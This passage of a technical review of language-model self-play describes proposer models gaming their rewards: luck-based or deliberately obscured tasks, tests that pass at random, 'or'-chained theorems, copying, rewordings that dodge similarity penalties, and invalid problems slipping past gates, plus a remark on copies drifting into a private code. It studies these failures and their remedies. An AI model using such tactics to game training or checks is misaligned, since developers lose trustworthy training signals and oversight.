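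The argument holds only if there are finitely many situations, nothing is random, the starting points cover the whole world, and Bob can store a separate response for every case. Under those conditions Bob can eventually master everything, which leaves Alice nothing to exploit. But a language model will never master every program or every proof. Absolute Zero's proposer supplies an input for each of its programs, so its abduction tasks always have an answer, but the solver may be able to find it only by luck.

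Even in these small worlds, the tasks Alice sets may not be the ones the researchers care about. One experiment used a maze with a light switch, a key and a door, and tested Bob on a task that always began in the dark. When only 30 percent of self-play episodes began in the dark, self-play worked well if Bob had to undo Alice's actions, because he often had to turn the light back on, but it worked poorly if he had to repeat her actions.

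### The proposer's best strategy

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to plant bugs in real software projects and to repair them. Its score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two tests made of real software issues. But they argue in an appendix that a sufficiently intelligent proposer could stop the solver from learning anything useful.

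Their proposer loses 1 point if a bug fails a set of automatic checks, such as whether it makes working tests fail. It loses 0.8 if none or all of eight repair attempts succeed. Otherwise it earns 1 − 1.8s, where s is the solve rate. One success in eight pays best, at 0.775, but the proposer cannot choose the number of successes. It can only influence p, the solver's true chance on each attempt. If p is one in eight, all eight attempts fail about a third of the time. Averaging over the possible outcomes gives an expected reward of

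1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

This is highest when p is about 0.26 (Wei and colleagues put the optimum at around 0.2). The formula does not account for why the solver succeeds a quarter of the time.

A proposer could pick a random whole number from 1 to N and ask the solver to guess it with no hints. The solver's chance of guessing correctly is 1/N on every attempt, no matter how much it has learned.

| Range of the hidden number | Chance per guess | Expected reward, Wei and colleagues' formula | Expected reward, Absolute Zero's formula |
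|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.01 | −0.68 | 0.07 |

A proposer that asks the solver to guess a random number from 1 to 4 gets within a thousandth of the maximum reward under both formulas throughout training. The solver's weights still change, because some guesses are right and others wrong, but each update only favours whichever number happened to be correct.

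Wei and colleagues call a proposer that can do this the dominant challenger. If it may edit the tests, it can write one that passes at random with the preferred probability. Requiring tests to give the same result every time does not help much, because the test can compute a scrambled number from the text of the repaired code and pass or fail on that. Each distinct repair then gets a fixed but effectively random verdict. If the original code must pass, the test can recognise it and make an exception. Even with tests it cannot touch, the proposer can add a randomly failing function to the program and then make the whole codebase so hard to read that the solver cannot find it. (Strictly, this strategy is not dominant, since the solver could deliberately do worse, but it has no reason to.)

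Absolute Zero rejects a program whose output differs between two runs. A program that returns a random number from 1 to 4 passes this check a quarter of the time, and the proposer loses a point when it fails, so proposing such programs loses reward on average. But a deterministic program can also make the solver guess, for example by putting its input through a long chain of arithmetic and returning the remainder after division by four. If a solver that cannot follow the arithmetic is asked for an input that gives 1, about a quarter of its guesses will be right.

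In the other strategy, the tunnel-vision challenger, the proposer finds one adjustable source of difficulty and keeps increasing it, without relying on randomness. In Wei and colleagues' example, long multiplication, the proposer adds digits as the solver improves. No solver can multiply numbers of unlimited length, so there is always a length at which it succeeds at the preferred rate. The proposer can also make problems harder by joining them together. If the solver gets each of two unrelated problems right half the time, its chance of getting both right is 0.25. With this strategy the solver may learn something real, but only about the proposer's chosen subject.

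Wei and colleagues conclude that developers should not want self-play to explore everything the rules allow, as they would in Go. They recommend basing problems on large and varied real data, such as code repositories, and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions, though it could still learn to pass the checks and roughly estimate difficulty. They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's natural language without continued exposure to human language, because two copies of a model could drift into a private code that works better for the game.

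The appendix describes what a proposer could do, but a model would probably have to understand its own training setup to find the dominant strategy. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the proposer seems to have hardly responded to the solve rate. The solver did almost as well when they rewarded the proposer only for passing the checks. They suspect that the proposer can learn little about how to write a better bug from a single noisy number. If so, this weak learning may also have protected the system by keeping the proposer from learning to hit the target solve rate with worthless problems.

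### What three kinds of reward still pay for

Designers have tried rewarding the proposer for the solver's failures, for an intermediate solve rate, and for regret, the gap between the solver's result and the best achievable one.

| Proposer's reward | Impossible problems | Problems decided by luck | One narrow kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's failure | Pays the most | Pays well if success is rare | Pays |
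| Middle solve rate | Pays nothing | Pays up to the maximum | Pays |
| Regret | Pays nothing | Pays if the best result assumes hidden knowledge, or if the estimate counts lucky attempts | Pays while a stronger solver stays ahead |

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) rewarded the proposer when the solver did poorly. The proposer wrote instructions, a separate reward model scored the solver's responses, and the proposer earned the negative of the average score. A penalty for departing from the original model discouraged it from producing meaningless text. Even so, some runs ended in what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most instructions with Python code, whether or not that helped. The published sample instructions also became nearly impossible to carry out. After 1,000 steps, the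 proposer asked for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a single 12-litre scuba tank.

Kuba and colleagues responded by having the original model rate each exchange from 0 to 7, with points for a clear instruction and a useful answer, and adding this rating to both players' rewards. The game was then no longer zero-sum, but rewarding both players for the same thing creates a risk of collusion. When training started from a model that had already had ordinary reinforcement learning, the zero-sum version lowered the win rate against the untrained model from 40.9 to 40.0 percent, while the version with the rating raised it to 43.1 percent. When training started from the untrained model, the two versions reached similar win rates, 40.1 and 40.6 percent, so rewarding the proposer for the solver's failures did not ruin training in that case.

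The case for a middle solve rate comes partly from research on automatically generated mazes. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) scores each maze by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The paper interprets p as the chance of a successful attempt the agent can learn from, and 1 − p as the room for improvement. Training on the highest-scoring mazes beat several established methods in four test environments. But 1 − p measures room for improvement only if practice can raise p. In the guessing game, 1 − p is just the chance of guessing wrong, yet a coin toss gets the maximum score of 0.25.

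### Regret and the lucky opponent

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced a way to estimate regret with a second solver. Their method, PAIRED, trains a maze builder, a "protagonist" whose ability the researchers care about, and an "antagonist" on the builder's side. The builder and antagonist both earn

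regret = antagonist's reward − protagonist's reward

In an impossible maze, the antagonist and the protagonist both score zero, so the builder earns nothing. To earn a reward, it has to find mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. If the solvers also score more for faster solutions, the builder does best with the easiest such maze, because the antagonist finishes it soonest.

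This game is also zero-sum, with the builder and antagonist acting as one player. Dennis and colleagues prove that if that team plays a joint best response and the game is at equilibrium, the protagonist minimises its worst regret over all mazes. If some strategy can solve every solvable problem, and the rewards for success and failure are far enough apart, a solver that minimises its worst regret will also solve every solvable problem. The plain zero-sum game doesn't guarantee this ability even at equilibrium, but nothing ensures that training reaches the equilibrium in this game.

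PAIRED's protagonist agent also did better than agents trained by two other methods on mazes designed by people. It solved a labyrinth in 40 percent of trials and a harder maze in 18 percent. An agent trained against a maze builder that was rewarded when the agent failed solved them in 10 and 0 percent of trials, and an agent trained on random mazes solved neither.

The regret estimate used by Dennis and colleagues can still reward luck. To reduce noise, they subtract the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score. Suppose two solvers with no information about a number from 1 to 4 each guess it eight times. The antagonist has a 90 percent chance of being right at least once, and the protagonist's average is 0.25, so the estimated regret averages 0.65 even though neither solver has information the other lacks. In this guessing game, the estimate always has the same expected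 value as Absolute Zero's reward.

Exact regret has a similar weakness when it compares the solver with one that knows the hidden answer. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) give the example of a T-shaped corridor with a goal hidden at one end of the crossbar. The agent earns 1 for choosing the correct end and −1 for the wrong one. It can only guess, so it averages 0, while the best strategy for that corridor earns 1. The regret is 1.0, and no training can lower it. Ordinary mazes, which the agent could learn to solve, have a regret of at most 0.9, so a builder that maximises regret keeps choosing the corridors and never presents the mazes. Beukman and colleagues propose fixing the agent's behaviour on the corridors once it can do no better there, then starting a new regret game on the remaining mazes.

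Most practical systems don't compute regret exactly, and Rutherford and colleagues found that two popular estimates track it poorly. They tested the estimates on 2,500 robot-navigation mazes, with the agent's success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Neither estimate reliably identified the mazes the agent solved only sometimes. Agents trained with these estimates spent much of their time on mazes they had already mastered.

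### Rewarding a problem for where it moves the solver

*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the difficulty reward with an estimate of whether training on a problem would help the solver on chosen reference problems. For each proposed problem with a verified solution, the system calculates a gradient, which describes how to change each weight to make that solution more probable. It does the same for the reference solutions and compares the two directions:

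reward = (g · g_ref) ÷ (‖g‖ × ‖g_ref‖)

Here g is the gradient for the proposed problem and g_ref is the gradient for the reference. The result is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For a small training step, a positive value means that learning the proposed solution should also make the reference solutions more probable. Only problems with a solve rate strictly between 0 and 1 are eligible. A hidden-number problem would probably receive a low reward, because making the answer "3" more probable has little in common with learning to solve equations.

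The researchers put this reward into Absolute Zero, with 32 mathematics problems and their worked solutions as the reference. The proposer never saw those problems and continued to write Python tasks. Over three runs, average accuracy was 58.4 percent in coding and 50.4 percent in mathematics, compared with 56.9 and 47.7 percent under the original difficulty reward. The mathematics scores varied a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points for the new reward. Training for 200 steps took 95 GPU-hours with the new reward and 71 with the original. When both methods had used about 69 GPU-hours, the new one led by only 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. It also had information about the target subject that the original lacked. The difficulty reward had no visible benefit in mathematics, since a single run with an unrewarded proposer reached 48.0 percent.

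A second experiment, in theorem proving, exposed a new shortcut. The reference was the solver's own proof of an existing theorem, and the proposer saw that theorem when writing a new one. The easiest way to match the reference gradient was to copy the theorem. By iteration 75, 96 percent of eligible proposals were near-copies, many differing only in variable names. The researchers then multiplied the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original, which kept copying below 0.5 percent from iteration 60 on. With this correction, CompassPlay matched the difficulty reward's final total of proved theorems with 40 percent fewer GPU-hours. After all 150 iterations, it had proved 2,031 of 3,323 theorems, against 2,010 with the difficulty reward, in one run of each.

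### Hard for the solver, or instructive?

Zhao and colleagues define the ideal proposer reward in Absolute Zero as the improvement expected from training on a task, but in its place they use 1 − s, where s is the solve rate. The two can differ widely. A solver may succeed a quarter of the time because it is guessing, makes slips in long arithmetic, or has half-learned a method that it could use elsewhere. The solve rate is the same in all three cases, but training on the task is likely to make the solver better at other problems only in the last. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that, for training programmes in general, past performance may not be enough to predict the effects of practising a task.

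Measuring the solver's improvement directly takes a lot of compute. SOAR, an earlier system, trains a copy of the solver on a group of proposed problems, tests the copy on reference problems and rewards the proposer for the gain in accuracy. *CompassPlay* rebuilt SOAR with some changes, and each step needed 16 short training runs, which produced only two to four different reward values for 256 problems. That was too few to show which problems had helped. The full experiment, run only once, took 109 GPU-hours and left the solver worse at both coding and mathematics than when it started.

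A measured gain also depends on the test. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trains language models as mathematics tutors and rewards them for what a simulated student can do after tutoring. Whether this reward favoured teaching over telling the student the answer depended on how the researchers measured learning. They also trained against a single student model with fixed weights, and they warn that a tutor may learn to correct that student's particular mistakes.

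## How do proposers drift toward useless problems?

A solve-rate reward does not distinguish useless problems from instructive ones, so a proposer will probably end up generating whichever kind it can produce more reliably. One theorem-proving proposer trained long enough to show this, and its problems got worse as its reward increased.

### Two hundred rounds on one set of theorems

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The Lean compiler accepts a proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones, so it is as close to a perfect verifier as any in this field. The model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, has seven billion weights and had already been trained extensively on Lean with reinforcement learning.

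The aim was to prove as many theorems as possible from a fixed set of 3,323, most of them machine translations of school, competition and undergraduate problems. To keep the set hard, the researchers removed theorems that two earlier provers could often prove. They also removed theorems that one of those provers had disproved, and others that a general language model judged impossible as stated.

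In each round, the solver makes eight attempts at every theorem in the set. For each theorem that the solver has never proved, the proposer reads the theorem and writes one simpler problem that should help with it. The solver also makes eight attempts at this problem, and Lean checks every attempt. The solver then trains on its correct proofs of problems with a solve rate of 0.5 or less. The proposer starts as a copy of the same model and trains separately.

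The main run lasted about 200 rounds and generated just over 6 billion tokens. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) trained an earlier Lean prover for 48 rounds but generated 51.3 billion tokens, because it used a much larger set of theorems. The number of rounds probably matters more than the amount of text for studying drift, since the proposer changes only when training updates it.

### Chains of "or"

In one version of the experiment, the proposer's reward depended only on the solve rate, s. The proposer earned 1 − s, or zero if every attempt failed or if the problem was among the easiest 30 percent in the batch. This is close to Absolute Zero's formula, but with a cut-off for easy problems that moves as the solver improves.

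Bailey and colleagues found that after about 4 million outputs had been sampled from the model, the proposer began to supply many more solvable problems, and the conclusions of its theorems turned into long chains of the form "A or B or C". Over 80 percent of its problems came to have an "or" in the conclusion, compared with under 10 percent of the target theorems. The average conclusion grew to almost ten times the length of those in the target set.

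The published examples include two problems written for the same unsolved theorem about side lengths. By round 195, a proposer with an additional reward for quality had written a version that assumed the sides were in order of size, a sensible step because a proof of the original theorem has to treat the possible orders case by case. The proposer without the quality reward had written a convoluted set of alternatives.

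The experiment does not establish why "or" statements earned such high rewards, but the reason may be that an "or" statement is true if any one of its clauses is true. Suppose that each claim a proposer writes has a 30 percent chance of being within the solver's reach. A single claim then earns nothing 70 percent of the time. If the proposer joins five unrelated claims with "or", at least one is within reach 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Much of the difficulty is in finding that clause, as in the game of guessing a hidden number, and the solver will often pick the wrong one, which keeps the solve rate low and the reward high. The proposer can therefore keep producing solvable but difficult problems without finding any new mathematics.

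The solver proved fewer of the target theorems with this proposer than with the one that had the quality reward, even though this proposer did well by the usual measures. It gave the solver many more solvable problems, and Lean had checked every proof that the solver trained on. Checking the proofs did not prevent the drift, because a correct proof passes even if the theorem is pointless.

### Adding a reward for quality

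To counter the drift, Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the Guide. It is another copy of the starting model, and its weights stay fixed during self-play. It reads the unsolved theorem and the proposed problem and rates the problem's quality. The proposer's reward becomes

R = R_solve × R_guide

where R_solve is the solve-rate reward described above. The Guide gives three ratings, which the training program combines:

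R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance to the unsolved theorem runs from 0 to 5. The complexity of the conclusion runs from 0, for a single plain statement, to 4, for many unrelated alternatives or deeply nested logic. Redundancy is 1 if the problem contains assumptions that its proof does not need, and 0 otherwise. The highest possible score is 8, but the whole score is zero if complexity is 3 or 4.

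Suppose the solver proves a lemma (a smaller result used to prove a larger one) in 2 of 8 attempts, so R_solve = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The Guide rates it 4 for relevance, 0 for complexity and 0 for redundancy, so R_guide = 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The reward is 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. The table compares this lemma with three other invented problems, assuming that none is among the easiest 30 percent.

| Problem | Successes out of 8 | R_solve | Relevance, complexity, redundancy | R_guide | R |
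|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, simple lemma | 2 | 0.75 | 4, 0, 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Useful, simple lemma, easier to prove | 5 | 0.375 | 4, 0, 0 | 7 | 2.63 |
| Chain of unrelated "or" clauses | 1 | 0.875 | 2, 4, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple theorem on an unrelated subject | 1 | 0.875 | 1, 0, 0 | 4 | 3.50 |

The "or" chain would earn more than either useful lemma if the reward depended only on solve rate, but multiplying by the Guide's score reduces the chain's reward to zero. The formula penalizes irrelevance less, and the unrelated theorem still earns more than the easier of the two useful lemmas. Before each update, the training program rescales the rewards in the batch to run from 0 to 1 without changing their order.

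With the Guide, the proposer's conclusions stayed close to the target theorems in length and in their use of "or". The average Guide score stayed high throughout while the solve-rate reward rose, so the proposer had learned to adjust difficulty without losing the qualities that the Guide rated.

However, people did much of the work of recognising bad problems. Bailey and colleagues did a long trial run, read the proposer's output, and rewrote the Guide's instructions to give lower scores to problems with the flaws they found. The final instructions include unrelated "or" clauses as a flaw. The result shows that a seven-billion-weight model can apply a standard that people wrote after seeing examples of the drift. It is weaker evidence that the model would recognise a new kind of useless problem on its own. The researchers also expect that a Guide with fixed weights will not be enough for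 the hardest theorems, because the kind of problem that helps will change as the solver improves.

The Guide also affects only the proposer's reward. The solver still trains on a problem that the Guide gives a low rating, as long as the problem is solvable and hard enough. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) instead uses a data gate that keeps rejected problems out of the training pool.

### How much each part contributed

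The main measure of success is the cumulative solve rate, the share of the 3,323 theorems that the solver has proved at least once. To estimate where each version would level off, Bailey and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to its results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the number of generations, R₀ is the initial solve rate and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the number of generations at which the solve rate is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the rise is.

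| Version | Proposer sees an unsolved theorem | Proposer is trained | Guide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Yes | Yes | No | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Worse than "No Guide", better than reinforcement learning alone |
| No unsolved theorem shown | No | Yes | No | No better than reinforcement learning alone |
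| Reinforcement learning alone | No proposer | – | – | The full system's ceiling is 7% higher |

The Guide raised the fitted ceiling by 1.6 points, or about 53 theorems. To test how stable such estimates are, the researchers refitted the full system's curve 100 times, each time on a random half of the data. The ceiling varied with a standard deviation of 1.1 percent, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. The Guide's effect is only slightly larger. If each of the two ceilings varies by 1.1 points, the difference between them varies by about 1.6 (1.1 × √2), as much as the effect itself. Cutting the last 30 percent of the data also lowered the full system's ceiling by 1.6 percent. Refitting one run's data also doesn't measure how much a second training run would differ.

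The measured solve rates are better evidence for the Guide, because the full system had a higher solve rate than the version without it throughout training. That lead began before the proposer's output collapsed at about 4 million generations, so part of the Guide's benefit must have come from something other than preventing "or" chains, perhaps from favouring relevant problems.

Showing the proposer an unsolved theorem mattered more than the Guide. When the prompt instead asked for an interesting theorem from any area of mathematics, the proposer wrote many hard but solvable problems, but the solver did no better on the target set than with reinforcement learning alone. This version also lacked a Guide, so the fair comparison is with "No Guide", which did show the proposer an unsolved theorem and performed much better. A solve-rate reward can still produce useful training if the prompt ties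 the proposer's problems to a particular goal.

Freezing the proposer prevents drift, but it also stops the proposer from learning. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, took this approach, using a fixed Gemini model to write variations on a problem. In the experiment where the proposer drifted into "or" chains, however, a frozen proposer supplied fewer useful problems as the solver improved. The drifting proposer wasted much of its later output but still led to more proved theorems than the frozen one.

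After 8 million generations, the full system had proved almost 10 percent of the 1,346 theorems that reinforcement learning alone never proved, though the reinforcement learning run stopped at 4 million. By 6.3 million generations, the full system had also proved more theorems than a version of the model with 671 billion weights proved in four attempts at each. The larger model had not trained on the target set, so this comparison reflects the value of long practice more than the ability of the two models.

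Bailey and colleagues also looked for signs that the proposed problems worked as stepping stones. For the last 300 theorems that the solver proved, they counted how often it had trained on problems written for that theorem. It trained on them more often as it got closer to its first proof of the theorem. Useful stepping stones would produce this pattern, but so would general improvement in the solver. Withholding the problems written for some theorems and comparing the results would help separate the two explanations.

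### When the solver becomes too predictable

A proposer can also fail to learn because the solver's attempts have become too similar. This happens when the solver's entropy is low, meaning that it concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens. The solver then writes nearly the same proof every time, so its eight attempts tend to succeed or fail together.

If the solver has a 50 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, all eight attempts have the same result less than 1 percent of the time. At a success rate of 2 or 98 percent, this happens 85 percent of the time. The proposer earns nothing when the measured solve rate is 0 or 1, so few of these very hard or very easy problems earn a reward, and the proposer gets almost no information about what to write next.

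When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a relative of GRPO that limits the size of updates differently, the solver's entropy fell quickly, its solve rates clustered at 0 and 1, and the proposer's reward did not improve. They had chosen CISPO because an earlier comparison found that it reached a higher final accuracy than similar methods. The run with a proposer had essentially the same fitted ceiling as CISPO without one, even though it used both the Guide and the unsolved theorems.

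The main experiment used REINFORCE½, which trains only on correct proofs of problems with a solve rate of 0.5 or less. With this rule and a working proposer, the solver's entropy remained stable and the proposed problems had a wide range of solve rates. Without a proposer, entropy fell under this rule too, though more slowly than under CISPO. New problems therefore seem to help keep the solver's outputs varied, and this variety gives the proposer something to learn from.

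The difference between the two rules may come from how they treat problems the solver has nearly mastered. If seven of eight attempts succeed, CISPO still makes the successful proofs more probable, while REINFORCE½ drops the problem. The experiment changed the whole rule at once, so it cannot confirm this explanation. The researchers think CISPO could still work with a reward for entropy or a penalty for moving away from the original model.

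This failure and the drift into "or" chains need different remedies. The Guide changes which problems get the highest reward, but it cannot help when almost every problem has a solve rate of 0 or 1, because R_solve is zero for those problems and so is the product.

### Earlier attempts to keep conjectures natural

Dong and Ma had already designed *STP* with artificial difficulty in mind. Their system trains one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer sees a theorem that the model has already proved, the proof, and usually a lemma used in that proof, and writes a related conjecture. The solver attempts each conjecture 32 times. The proposer then trains on conjectures that the solver proved in at least one but no more than a quarter of its attempts, provided that the solver's proof used the lemma.

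The case for generating conjectures was strong. At one stage of a run with Isabelle, another proof checker, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the remaining theorems succeeded, so the model learned almost nothing from practicing on them directly. But the solver proved at least 47 percent of the generated conjectures. In Lean, the system eventually proved 28.5 percent of a large set of theorems, compared with 13.2 percent for the best earlier method, which alternated between attempting given theorems and training on the successful proofs.

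To discourage conjectures that are difficult only because they are complicated, Dong and Ma calculate an "elegancy" score:

elegancy = length of the shortest correct proof ÷ length of the conjecture

The filter removes the lowest-scoring 20 percent of conjectures. A conjecture that joins many clauses with "or" would usually score badly, because the statement is long but its proof may need only one clause. However, the cut-off depends on the other conjectures in the same round. If they all become more convoluted, the cut-off falls and the filter still keeps 80 percent. The Guide's scale has a fixed limit on complexity instead, so the Guide could in principle reject a whole batch.

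Another kind of drift appeared in early runs of *STP*, where most conjectures became exercises in algebraic manipulation even when the starting theorem was about number theory. Dong and Ma reweighted the conjectures to make the mix as similar as possible to the theorems the model had not yet proved, measuring similarity with the model's internal representations.

Bailey and colleagues, who include Dong and Ma, later ran *STP* on their 3,323 theorems. Their own system overtook it after about 1 million generations. The two systems differ in too many ways for this result to show that the Guide is better than the elegancy filter. *STP* starts from solved theorems instead of unsolved ones, and it trains the solver with a different rule. When that rule was tested without a proposer, entropy fell to a low level early and training stalled once new proofs became rare.

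Proposers tended towards complicated conjectures before either system existed. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Minimo from only the axioms of logic, arithmetic or group theory to generate hard but provable conjectures. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, describe its conjectures as becoming longer and more complicated rather than deeper.

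Chen and Li represent theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if every prover of a given type has nearly the same chance of proving each. They prove that the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially even if the proposer moves at random between linked theorems, provided the network is well enough connected and some assumptions about learning hold. But most of these theorems could be ever longer arithmetic problems. Chen and Li therefore propose also counting the theorems within a fixed number of links of one the prover can already prove. On this count, a prover that knows six theorems in two separate regions of the network can score higher than one that knows six neighbouring theorems. The proposal is mathematical, and a practical system would have to learn the network's structure from data.

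### Beyond theorem proving

Proposers drift similarly in other subjects, though the measurements are less detailed. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) warns that when a proposer is rewarded only for a middling solve rate, using R-Zero's formula, it often writes badly posed or unsolvable tasks that only seem difficult. The system therefore rewards a task only if it passes a separate quality check. Other proposers have drifted toward trivial problems or ambiguous programs.

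*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) trains models on problems that ask for the best value of a quantity under given constraints. Like the system with the Guide, it multiplies several scores to get the proposer's reward. The scores measure whether the problem is valid, whether the proposer's own code for it is correct, and whether the problem's structure is informative for the solver. It judges structure against problems that are moderately hard for the current solver, so the standard changes as the solver improves. This reward did better than one based on the solve rate.

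Rewarding novelty alone was less successful. *CompassPlay* tested a theorem proposer whose reward depended only on how much the wording of a new theorem differed from the one in its prompt. The proposer stopped copying, but averaged over the first 115 rounds, the solver had proved 7.9 fewer target theorems than with a plain difficulty reward. When the proposer was rewarded only for matching gradients, the solver had proved 3.1 more than with the difficulty reward, even though that proposer did copy. Each reward was tested in only one run, and the solver had proved about 2,000 theorems by the end, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

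## Why do problems that look varied keep repeating themselves?

Rewarding a proposer for new wording can stop it from copying, but two problems can differ in almost every word and still be solved the same way. A solver that trains on both gets little more than extra practice at one procedure. R-Zero penalizes its proposer for repetition, yet by the fifth round most of its problems belonged to a few types.

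### How R-Zero penalises repetition

R-Zero measures similarity with BLEU, a score that researchers devised in 2002 to grade machine translations. BLEU counts the short runs of words that two texts share. It is close to 1 for nearly identical texts and close to 0 for texts with little wording in common. The training program uses BLEU to group the problems in a batch into clusters, then subtracts a penalty from each problem's reward:

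penalty = number of problems in its cluster ÷ number of problems in the batch

If 40 percent of a batch falls into one cluster, each of those problems gets a penalty of 0.4, compared with a maximum difficulty reward of 1. But if their wording varies enough that BLEU-based clustering splits them evenly into 22 clusters, the penalty for each is less than 0.02.

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-5.6-Sol to sort 200 problems from R-Zero's fifth round by what the solver had to do. The three largest types made up 59.5 percent of the sample, and R-Zero's method split the largest type into 22 clusters.

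GRPO can also cancel the penalty, because it compares each problem only with others in a small group, often of four. If nine in ten problems follow one template, all four problems will follow it in about two-thirds of groups. Even if BLEU detected the template, all four would receive the same penalty, so it would not affect the update.

*G-Zero* (2026), which extends self-play to open-ended questions, still uses BLEU to keep the proposer's questions varied. Yu and colleagues found another side effect in R-Zero, whose problems grew steadily longer. They interpret this as reward hacking, since extra words can make problems look more varied or difficult without requiring deeper reasoning.

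### Old problems and new stories

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, describe two ways a proposer can avoid the penalty. It can reuse problems from earlier rounds, because the penalty compares only problems in the same batch. It can also change a problem's story but keep the procedure for solving it, because the penalty uses BLEU, which compares only words.

Several of the paper's sample problems ask how many ways the letters of "MATHEMATICS" can be arranged so that no two vowels are adjacent. The paper presents these as rewordings that BLEU might miss. However, two of them differ only in their opening words and have a BLEU score of about 0.7, so R-Zero would probably have put them in one cluster if they had appeared in the same batch. They came from different rounds, so the penalty never compared them.

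A problem's story can change while its equations stay the same. Suppose a farm has chickens and rabbits with 35 heads and 94 legs in total. With x chickens and y rabbits, x + y = 35 and 2x + 4y = 94, so there are 12 rabbits. A car park with 35 motorcycles and cars and 94 wheels gives the same two equations, so there are 12 cars. The two problems share few phrases, but a solver that can do one can do the other.

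Over five rounds of R-Zero, the average penalty fell while repetition rose, both within rounds and between them. Li, He and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare new problems with the three most similar earlier ones, and the share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71 to 84 percent. These shares are high partly because they told GPT-4o to count problems as duplicates if they used the same core method. The pool of earlier problems also grows each round, which makes a close match more likely even if the proposer stays the same. But in R-Diverse, where the pool also grew, the share fell from 59 to 53 percent.

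Repeating an old type of problem earns a reward only if the solver still finds it difficult. Li, He and colleagues tested R-Diverse's solver on 200 problems from the first round, graded against answers from GPT-4o. The solver got 47.5 percent right before training and 60.5 percent after five rounds. Old problems can therefore stay close to the difficulty that earns the highest reward.

### A memory and a comparison of solution code

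R-Diverse changes how R-Zero compares problems. A coding model turns each problem into a short Python function that solves it. The model is instructed to replace names such as "rabbits" with letters and to separate the numbers from the procedure, so the farm and car park problems produce nearly the same function. A second model converts the function into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. The training program then measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

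The system also keeps the embeddings of earlier problems that passed the data gate. A new problem loses

½ × max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ × max(0, average similarity − 0.25)

where both similarities are to the stored problems. If the closest stored problem has a similarity of 0.9 and the average is 0.35, the penalty is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. The first term discourages near-copies of a single problem, and the second discourages staying in an area that earlier rounds have already covered. Stored problems also make up 30 percent of the solver's training set, so that it does not forget what it has learned.

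A proposer whose reward ignores earlier rounds can return to problems it had abandoned, just as a game player can return to an abandoned strategy. A memory of earlier rounds works against this form of cycling.

| Average on seven mathematics tests | Model with 4 billion weights | Model with 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| R-Zero, best round | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| R-Zero, round 5 | 42.9 | 53.1 |
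| R-Diverse, round 1 | 49.0 | 54.2 |
| R-Diverse, round 2 | 50.1 | 54.7 |
| R-Diverse, round 3 | 50.7 | 55.4 |
| R-Diverse, round 4 | 51.6 | 56.0 |
| R-Diverse, round 5 | 52.6 | 56.5 |

R-Zero lost nearly all its gains on the smaller model, while R-Diverse improved in every round. Removing R-Diverse's memory lowered the smaller model's score from 52.6 to 49.6, and going back to comparing words lowered it to 50.5.

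The advantage was much smaller when Li, Huang and colleagues rebuilt R-Diverse from its published description. Its best score within five rounds was 49.8, against 49.1 for R-Zero. They used the published settings, but they were testing a competitor to their own system. They also compared best rounds, which does not test whether R-Diverse prevents the later decline.

### Invalid problems build up too

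Li, Huang and colleagues found that many of R-Zero's problems had no proper answer. They had GPT-5.6-Sol judge 200 problems from each round, and the share it judged valid fell from 76.5 percent in the first round to 39.5 percent in the fifth. In a larger collection of 1,317 invalid problems, 29 percent contradicted themselves, 28 percent had no solution and 24 percent were ambiguous.

R-Zero's data gate made this worse. It keeps problems on which the solver's answers partly agree. Only 27.6 percent of the fifth-round problems that passed the gate were valid, and an invalid problem was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. An ambiguous problem may split the solver's votes between two readings, which looks the same as moderate difficulty. The gate also discards valid problems that the solver answers consistently.

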